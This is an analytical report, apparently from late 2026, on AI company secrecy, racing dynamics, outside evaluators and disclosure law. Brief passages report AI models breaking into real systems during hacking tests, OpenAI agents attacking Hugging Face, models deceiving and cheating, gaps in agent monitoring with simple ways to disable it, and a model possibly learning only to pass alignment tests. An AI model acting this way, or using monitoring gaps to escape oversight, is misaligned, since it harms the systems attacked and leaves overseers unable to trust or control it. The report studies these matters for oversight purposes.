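Cryptography provided another test. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US bodies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

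Neither the agencies nor the companies said which systems were affected. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed he had received a briefing and called the matter "a big deal", but said he couldn't give all the details yet, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

Anthropic had just published other cryptographic results in full. IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026) reported that British officials said these were separate from the undisclosed discoveries. The published results included a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that attacks some of the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It beats earlier methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses, and is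 far slower than they are for keys in actual use. ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026) reported that Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers before publishing. Full publication was the right choice, because attackers gain nothing practical from these papers, while cryptographers learn that one family of methods may have undiscovered weaknesses.

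The answer is different if the undisclosed discoveries affect systems in use. Replacement standards are ready, but adoption is slow, and American and British officials had been aiming to finish the change by the start of 2031. Publishing the details now could give attackers years to exploit them, whereas a warning without the details still gives defenders a reason to hurry. This is similar to the private warning in the worked example, except that the agencies told the public that the discoveries exist.

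That publicity had drawbacks. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. A business that doesn't know which of its systems are affected can't decide which to replace first. If Tao is right about rumours, the announcement will also have prompted other groups to look for the same weaknesses, though the agencies made this harder by not naming the systems.

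Replacing the algorithms won't protect messages that adversaries have already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read once they have the means. The only protection left for those messages is to keep the discovery from them for longer.

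## Does secrecy slow the race between AI companies?

Companies also withhold results to slow each other down. Anthropic gave this reason for rarely publishing capabilities research, and Amodei gave a similar one for holding back the first Claude in 2022. The argument has three premises:

1. Published advances help rivals catch up.
2. A company with close rivals does less safety work, because the time it spends on safety costs it its position.
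3. A company that gains a longer lead through secrecy will spend some of that lead on safety.

If all three hold, secrecy gives companies time to make AI safer. There is good evidence that publication helps rivals, but much less evidence that companies use a longer lead for safety work.

### Do published advances help rivals?

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a paper from 2017, argues that open publication would make the race closer. If every developer had the same algorithms, only computing power and data would separate them, so more developers would be near the front. Methods also seem to matter a great deal at the moment. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

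Anthropic redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, ETV Bharat reported. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

However, secrecy doesn't slow the company that practises it. METR found that much of the AI help behind the doubling of Anthropic's pace came from the company's own unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Staff who used the strongest one estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. These informal estimates are weak evidence, but Anthropic's benchmark scores also show an acceleration. Keeping such a model from rivals may hold them back while the leader moves ahead faster.

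Secrecy can also encourage investment. Bostrom describes an idea in economics, associated with Joseph Schumpeter, that a company earns more from an idea it can keep to itself and so has more reason to pay for the next one. He therefore couldn't tell whether a rule that made every company publish would speed up AI progress or slow it down. He thought a single company's decision to be more open would probably speed it up, which supports the racing argument when a company is deciding for itself how open to be.

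Bostrom points out that methods published long before the most dangerous systems exist would probably have spread by then even without publication. By this reasoning, a delay like Google's six-month embargo on some papers does little for safety unless it comes near the end of the race.

### Do close rivals make companies cut safety work?

Bostrom describes two ways a close race could lead companies to skip safety work. In the first, a company has built a very powerful system and needs six more months to develop and test ways to control it. If a rival is three months behind, the company would lose its lead by doing that work. In the second, the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A company far ahead could sell or use the slow version for a while, but a company with close rivals could not. If enough developers are near the front, he expects at least one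 to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

People inside the companies describe similar pressure. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not call for an immediate one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

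The employees know the pressure first-hand, but they didn't measure how much safety work it had displaced. Their employers also sometimes chose caution despite the competition. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that summer, and Anthropic had held back its Mythos-class models for months. Competition makes caution harder, but it doesn't force every company to give it up.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

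*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition could lead AI teams to cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

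A team can therefore win by being more capable or more careless. A team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.9 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI then has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that suits it best given what the others choose, an outcome game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

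**Teams know nothing, not even their own capability.** They are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. But the cut also adds 10 points of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of a safe win by 5 points. The two effects cancel, so both teams stay fully safe. With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the added disaster risk lowers its chance of a safe win by only 2 points, and all five cut their safety to 0.4.

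**Each team knows only its own capability.** A strong team will probably win anyway, so it has little reason to take risks. A weak team can win only if the others are even weaker, and it has little to lose by cutting safety. In the two-team example, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.2.

When every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety depends on how far ahead it is. At an enmity of 1, the second team would give up all its safety to win. To stay ahead, a leader with a lead of 0.3 must then limit its safety level to 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. The leader can be fully safe only if its lead is at least 1.

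With µ = 2, the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information raises the risk in every row. Companies can't choose the safest column, complete ignorance, because they know at least roughly how capable their own models are. Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was realistic in 2013, when nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company today can only choose whether to let rivals see its position. Hiding it lowers the risk by about 8 percentage points with two hostile teams, but by less than one with five teams.

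Other changes affect the risk much more. With five teams, halving the enmity lowers the risk by more than 20 points. When enmity is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, reducing the number of teams from five to two halves the risk. Withholding methods could help limit the number of serious competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust, and so to reach agreements. A company that hides its position could lose more from increased hostility than it gains from the secrecy.

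More information can also lower the risk. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 and capability matters little (µ = 0.5), the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when each also knows the other's.

The result depends on several assumptions. More safety always means less speed, the first AI decides the outcome of the race, and each team chooses its safety level only once. The teams can't negotiate, so their only response to news about a rival is to choose a different safety level. The information in the model is about how capable each team is, not how it became capable. Publishing a training method would raise other teams' capabilities, which are fixed in the model. The model is therefore better evidence about announcing test scores than about publishing techniques.

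### Seeing enough to agree

Negotiation could change the result, because companies that know each other's positions can agree to slow down together. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that people are often too pessimistic about this because they treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by rushing no matter what the other does.

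Carlsmith gives an example with two countries. If your country builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction. If the other country does, the chance is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. When the other country rushes, you have a reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. But when it goes slowly, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, and that increase may well outweigh any advantage of winning. If so, neither country gains by changing course alone, whether both are rushing or both are going slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate.

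The figures are invented, and Carlsmith acknowledges that a competitor who doesn't believe in the danger would rush regardless. But in a stag hunt each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, so a company has less reason to slow down if it can't see whether its rivals have. Lifland recommends pausing AI research soon, partly to signal seriousness to China, which would work only if China could observe the pause.

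To agree on a limit, companies also need something they can measure. OpenAI published its perplexity values in the hope of reaching such an agreement, but doing so gave rivals the kind of information that raises the risk in the model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues that nobody can measure the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*. Measuring it is harder when companies keep models to themselves. thezvi notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included.

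Bostrom, who helped write the racing model, judges openness by what is shared. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about a company's goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share the benefits have less reason to cut corners. He sees mixed effects from openness about capabilities, which helps society prepare but may intensify the race. He worries most about sharing scientific methods and source code, which helps others build the same systems.

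Anthropic's handling of METR's report roughly follows Bostrom's division. The public learned how fast the company's models were improving but not exactly what was driving the change. But the redactions went further than the division requires. According to thezvi, they covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. METR said publicly that it had seen no significant bottlenecks, but outsiders can't examine the analysis behind that statement, and governments need to know whether the acceleration will continue.

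### Power and blind spots

Secrecy can also leave a few companies with abilities that nobody else has. Bostrom expects closed development to favour large organisations, because each developer has to make every discovery itself. OpenAI's founders originally gave this risk as a reason for openness. Co-founder Elon Musk argued in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was for as many people as possible to have AI. OpenAI has since become much more secretive, which illustrates Bostrom's point that a policy of openness isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of AI, because the company can reverse it.

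Bostrom is less sure than Musk that spreading AI widely is safer. If some future technology makes attack much easier than defence, having more independent owners raises the chance that one of them will use it. A smaller group might also find it easier to agree on limits, but this helps only if the companies do agree and someone can restrain them.

The AI Futures Project wants to slow the race without concentrating power in this way. In July 2026 it published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries. The group evidently thinks the race can be slowed without more secrecy.

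Secrecy may also make a company worse at judging its own safety. Bostrom argues that developers can fool themselves more easily about how safe a system is than about how capable it is, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders could correct that optimism if they could examine the system. A company may therefore spend some of the time it gains through secrecy on safety work that no outsider has checked.

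### What a company does with its lead

A longer lead helps safety only if the company slows down and uses the time for safety work, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead." The company can do this without falling behind only for as long as its lead lasts. The leading American companies are so close together that a company in Bostrom's example would probably run out of time before it finished its six months of work.

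Amodei thinks extra time is much more useful now than it was a few years ago. In his September essay, he compares studying the risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those behaviours directly. His argument supports saving any delay for later in the race, when researchers know how to use the extra time.

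A company could go further and drop out of the race, but Anthropic argues that it would then lose its influence over safety. Carlsmith accepts that the remaining companies would still pose the same kind of risk. But he notes that a company outside the race could keep publishing safety research for everyone and spend more of its resources on that research. It would have less access to the newest models, though, unless its former rivals gave it access.

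### The "race to the top"

In his November essay, Amodei argues for staying in front by describing a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competition pushes others to copy them. That company publishes safety techniques that rivals can adopt and uses recruitment to pressure them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

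This strategy depends on openness about safety, because rivals can't copy a practice they don't know about. Companies using it can still keep secret the methods that make their models more capable. The strategy also gives a leading company a reason to do so, since Amodei believes it works best for a company that is ahead.

Amodei admits that there is a "real tension", because a company that stays ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in thezvi that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He considers even Anthropic's best safety practices badly inadequate, so he doesn't think spreading them is worth a faster race to superintelligence. He also points out that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place.

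Mowshowitz finds the recruitment effect appealing and thinks its results are usually good, but he worries that it may mislead companies. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices, so other companies might overestimate how much those practices matter to recruits. Amodei's evidence is his own account of private conversations, and nobody has compared companies' practices before and after to see what they copied.

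Anthropic also benefits from the strategy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit that slowed every company equally would tend to preserve the leader's position. This is a reason not to let the leader design the limit alone, though it doesn't make the limit a bad idea.

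### Evidence that would support or weaken the argument

If publication helps rivals, they should take longer to match a method that a company withholds than a similar one it publishes. Companies could test this by recording when they first used a rival's published method and when they found a withheld one themselves. If the delays were about the same, secrecy would be doing little to slow rivals. The gap between open-weight and closed models is a cruder measure, because it also depends on chips and on copying models' answers.

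If the claim about safety work is right, companies will cut that work when a rival catches up. Anthropic has proposed measuring how much computing power goes to safety, as Infobae reported, but its published figure covers a single week. If several companies published the figure every quarter, a share that fell whenever competition got closer would support the claim. The time between the end of training and release would also be useful to measure. If a company tested its models for just as long when a rival was close behind, that would be evidence against the claim.

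Whether companies use a lead for safety is easier to observe, and the record so far is mixed. Anthropic kept several strong models to itself in 2026 and used them to speed up its research, which counts against the argument, but it then delayed its next pretraining run and adopted the 14-day wait. The argument would have stronger support if a company gained an unusually long lead and spent most of it on testing and safety work before training a more capable model.

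Companies' responses to disclosure would help show whether more information makes the race more dangerous. If competitors react to OpenAI's perplexity values and Anthropic's loss curve by starting training earlier or shortening tests, the result from Armstrong and colleagues will look more realistic. If they use the figures to agree on a limit and keep to it, the case for companies hiding their progress from each other will be much weaker.

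## How can outsiders check a company's restrictions and its reasons for them?

Outsiders know about most publication constraints only because the company announced them. A company can delay a training run, keep a new model away from its researchers for two weeks or tell someone to drop a paper without anyone outside seeing it. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, warns that a company could even lose control of its systems without the public knowing.

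Tech Trenches objected that outsiders can't check the dates of Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay. The best evidence that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining is still the prospectus it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the announcement. In it, the company listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

The filing is much weaker evidence of why Anthropic changed its schedule. A company whose chips or data weren't ready could describe the delay as caution, and an investor who suspected this would find it hard to prove. To check the reason, someone would need to read the internal schedule and talk to the staff who changed it.

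### Who decides what an evaluator may publish

An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's, could check the company's restrictions and its reasons for them. In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and a few days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". In October, however, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks.

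As late as 5 October, those people said, the companies wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October Anthropic seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators. The companies worried that evaluators' staff would take trade secrets to rivals, so they discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would also make it harder for one team to compare two companies.

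Reuters saw an existing contract that bars an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies routinely put such terms in their contracts, but an evaluator's most important finding may be confidential.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text of reports. It normally redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

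### Why trade secrets and evidence of risk overlap

An evaluator checking whether AI is speeding up a company's research would need to know how fast the company's unreleased models are improving, how much computing power it uses, which experiments its models can run alone and what still slows the work down. A competitor would want the same information, because it shows what to copy.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe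 without revealing the redacted information.

ETV Bharat quoted Sam McCandlish's worry about giving others a roadmap. If that worry is justified, publishing the evidence would increase the danger. But a company that cared only about its lead would redact the same passages.

Some details are sensitive because they would help people or AI systems get round a safeguard. In the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic admits that its monitoring of AI agents doesn't cover all their activity and that there are simple ways to disable it. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version. According to the blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic wanted to keep these details out of search indexes and AI training data, since a later model that had learned about the gaps could use them. The blog describes this as reasonable but still a notable gap in transparency.

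### Three levels of access

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the information and share their evidence and conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers.

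| Tier | What evaluators can see | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|
| First, used by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Enough for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can challenge in public |
| Third, used by METR | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Much the same as the second tier |

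Six METR employees have Anthropic computers and office space. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents or its own practices, although it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. A team with this access could probably confirm when pretraining starts, which would answer part of Tech Trenches' objection.

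Embedded evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Without access to the architecture, they would have to take a restriction like OpenAI's limit on recurrent depth on trust. In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the commitment to embedded evaluators but complained that the companies were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised, because the companies had intellectual property to hide.

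Money can also compromise an evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, but it directly pays its first embedded evaluator, Faculty, which is part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

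METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its assessments, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. However, AI companies give it free access to their models, and it depends on them to invite it back. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, investigated the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. Reuters reported that a planned two-day visit became six days over three visits, and that the investigators received the more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. The two groups said that OpenAI's redactions and their own edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also said that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

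### What METR concluded

Outside reviewers can examine a company's evidence and run their own tests, as METR did with one of Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the company's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

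An evaluator with its own tests can catch mistakes that a careful reader of the company's document would miss. For a review in March, METR (2026) combined non-public material from Anthropic with its own measurements of how Opus 4.6 handled programming tasks.

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the internal version of the August report. The reviewers did not have the access that METR's embedded team was getting. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

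Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So the redactions, whatever the reason for them, made the company look safer to the public than to readers of the full text.

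In November, METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, this time with extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Sometimes a company finds its own mistakes because an outsider asks for data. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. The company then scanned about 481 million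 transcripts and found no others as serious.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that evaluators' conclusions are enough. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Accountants can audit a company's books because they agree on what the entries mean. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Two competent evaluators could disagree about the same evidence, and if that evidence is secret, nobody else can judge between them. Six weeks later, METR published an assessment that left out most of its best evidence.

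### What staff can tell the public

Employees know about decisions that don't appear in any document an evaluator might read. Much of the evidence in earlier sections, including that on DeepMind's publication rules and OpenAI's reluctance over economic research, came from employees who spoke to journalists, usually anonymously.

In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that staff at Google DeepMind's London laboratory had signed broad non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to say negative things about the company. Many signed as a condition of being hired. Two employees described an internal group where dozens of colleagues discussed the clause and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. Nobody knew whether Google would enforce the clause, or legally could. One employee said that its main purpose was to intimidate people, even if it was unenforceable.

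A non-disparagement clause is harder to justify than a confidentiality clause. A confidentiality clause protects particular facts, such as a training method or a flaw in a safeguard, and a company can say what harm would follow if they got out. A non-disparagement clause applies even to criticism that reveals no secrets, so a company can't justify it by citing the risk of misuse or of a race between AI developers.

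The law protects some employees who speak anyway. In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, for example about a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. A worker who goes to a newspaper has to meet stricter conditions than one who goes to a regulator. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers, but it doesn't list journalists. A researcher whose manager stops an unflattering paper usually hasn't witnessed a crime or an immediate danger, so neither law would help much.

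Former employees can speak more freely. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 and said publicly that AI companies were not careful enough. He blamed the companies' culture more than any particular rule, according to thezvi in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. Benton left Anthropic to join METR, where he wants to show that independent checks are possible. Former employees know where to look, but they still owe their old employers confidentiality, and those who quit in protest may not be typical of their colleagues.

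### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it promised. Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in 2024. They promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks, and to disclose whether outside bodies such as government safety institutes took part in testing.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, Google's counterpart to Anthropic's system cards. It published a six-page version three weeks later, which one AI governance expert called "meager", and a longer report in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter in August, published by the campaign group PauseAI, that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". They also complained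 that Google would not confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model.

Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. This reply answered one of the lawmakers' questions five months after the release.

The dispute about timing depended on what counted as deployment. Google had called the March version a "preview" and promised a detailed report when the final version came out, although the public could already use the preview. The lawmakers therefore asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, and to publish its safety reports on a fixed timetable. OpenAI had also relied on a definition that spring, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model".

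Anyone could make this complaint by counting the days since the product's release, because both Google's promise and the product were public. This method doesn't work for a model that a company uses only internally, because outsiders have no release date to count from.

### Telling a safety reason from a commercial one

Even a complete record of what a company withheld wouldn't show its reasons, but outsiders can ask whether each restriction looks like one that a company worried about safety would choose.

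Outsiders can first check whether a restriction loses the company sales or part of its lead, because giving these up shows that something besides immediate profit mattered. Suppose an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to act mainly from caution or mainly for profit. Suppose also that a cautious company would hold back a lucrative model in six cases out of ten, and a profit-seeking one, hoping to improve its reputation, in one case out of ten. If the company holds the model back, the chance that it is cautious rises to 6/7, or about 86%. A redaction that protects the company's lead is much less informative. If a cautious company would make it in eight cases out of ten and a profit-seeking one in nine, the chance that the company is cautious falls from 50% to 8/17, or about 47%.

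Companies choose which costs to mention, though. Amodei listed costly safety decisions in reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic who had listed nine of Anthropic's actions that pointed the other way, including spending heavily to speed up AI research and ending its promise to pause. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of those decisions.

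Outsiders can also look at whether a company publishes findings that embarrass it. Anthropic disclosed in August that, for about eleven months, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where people rate a model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The disclosure makes Anthropic's reasons for redacting other information somewhat more believable. DeepMind's reported refusal to publish papers that showed Gemini in a bad light makes its reasons for withholding research less believable.

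A restriction is easier to defend if it has an end condition and an outside check, and these are also clues to the company's motive. A company that fears a particular misuse can usually say what would make it less likely, while one protecting its lead would rather keep the restriction for as long as the secret is valuable.

Two of Anthropic's restrictions come out differently.

| Question | Holding back Mythos-class models until June 2026 | Redactions in METR's November assessment |
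|---|---|---|
| Did it cost the company anything? | Yes, a large part of its lead, by Amodei's account | No, it protected the lead |
| Did embarrassing material come out too? | Hard to say, because the company withheld a product and reports of its danger were also good publicity | Partly, since METR published its unwelcome conclusions without most of the best evidence |
| Did it have an end condition? | Yes, better safeguards, and it ended when Anthropic trusted them | None, although McCandlish said the company was still weighing the pros and cons |
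| Could outsiders check it? | Yes, the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview and Epoch AI compared the public evidence | METR could, but nobody else can |

Safety is the more convincing explanation for the Mythos delay, though Anthropic's staff could use the models in the meantime. The answers about the redactions fit either a safety motive or a commercial one, and McCandlish gave both. Anthropic could make its safety reason easier to believe by setting a date to reconsider each redaction, since information about how to speed up research loses commercial value as rivals catch up.

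A company's restriction can fail these tests and still be justified. Keeping a model's weights secret is one of the best-supported safety measures, even though it requires no sacrifice from the company, has no end date and protects its business.

### A ladder of disclosure

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level scale for publishing AI safety research, instead of the yes-or-no choice assumed in most disputes about secrecy.

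| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the testing procedure, overall results and a summary of what remains uncertain |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details such as weights or attack methods, plus a record of why they removed them |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, shared only with vetted outsiders who try to repeat or break the work |
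| L3, delayed release | A notice now that the material exists and why it is secret, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

Navaie wants to separate openness about evidence from openness about capabilities. Drug companies publish trial protocols and side effects, but not how they manufacture a drug. An AI company could likewise show how it tested a safeguard without showing how it trained the model.

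A company can combine the levels. Anthropic already applies L1 and L2 to the weaknesses in its monitoring. It acknowledges in its public report that they exist, and METR's reviewers could read about them. Under L3, it would also commit to publishing the details after fixing the weaknesses.

Navaie adds a procedure to keep "too dangerous to publish" from becoming an excuse. A restriction can't go ahead until a committee has put five things in writing: who could misuse the material and how, how likely and how serious the harm would be, whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it, which level of the ladder applies, and when the committee will review the decision. A public log records what kind of material is secret, the date of the next review and the names of the committee members. Anyone can contest the decision before a new committee, and at least half of its members must have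 had no part in the first one.

The public already had a reason for the redactions in METR's November assessment and a table of what was missing. Navaie's procedure would add a review date, named people who answer for the decision and a way to appeal. It would work less well for the redactions that METR could hardly describe, because describing them in a log can reveal the secret. It is also difficult to separate evidence from capabilities when the question is how fast a company's research is progressing, since much of the evidence describes how the research works.

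The committee could also lack independence. It includes the lead researcher, a safety reviewer who didn't work on the study and an outside expert, but the company's own safety team can replace the expert if the knowledge is proprietary. Navaie requires a named external reviewer for any claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk, but for lesser claims every member could work for the company.

Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. Only one met his standard for transparency. The sample is tiny and he was the only person judging the papers, so the figures give only a rough indication of current practice.

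He hopes that journals, funders and laboratories will adopt the rules. A journal can refuse a paper that doesn't follow them, and a funder can withhold a grant. Neither can enforce the rules on a company that pays for its own research and doesn't submit it to journals.

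## What do governments require companies to disclose or to withhold?

Unlike journals and funders, governments can make AI companies follow disclosure rules. Three American states and the European Union now require developers to publish or report information about their most capable models. Meanwhile, the US federal government has ordered or asked companies to keep some of those models from foreign users and foreign testers.

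### What three American states require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of the Illinois duties start a year later. All three laws define a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

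These large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how they test for catastrophic risk, set capability thresholds and protect unreleased weights. The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. By the time a company deploys a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

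Companies report other matters only to state officials. The laws differ mainly in their deadlines, audits and penalties, which the law firm Latham & Watkins compares in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and, for incidents, the attorney general |
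| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
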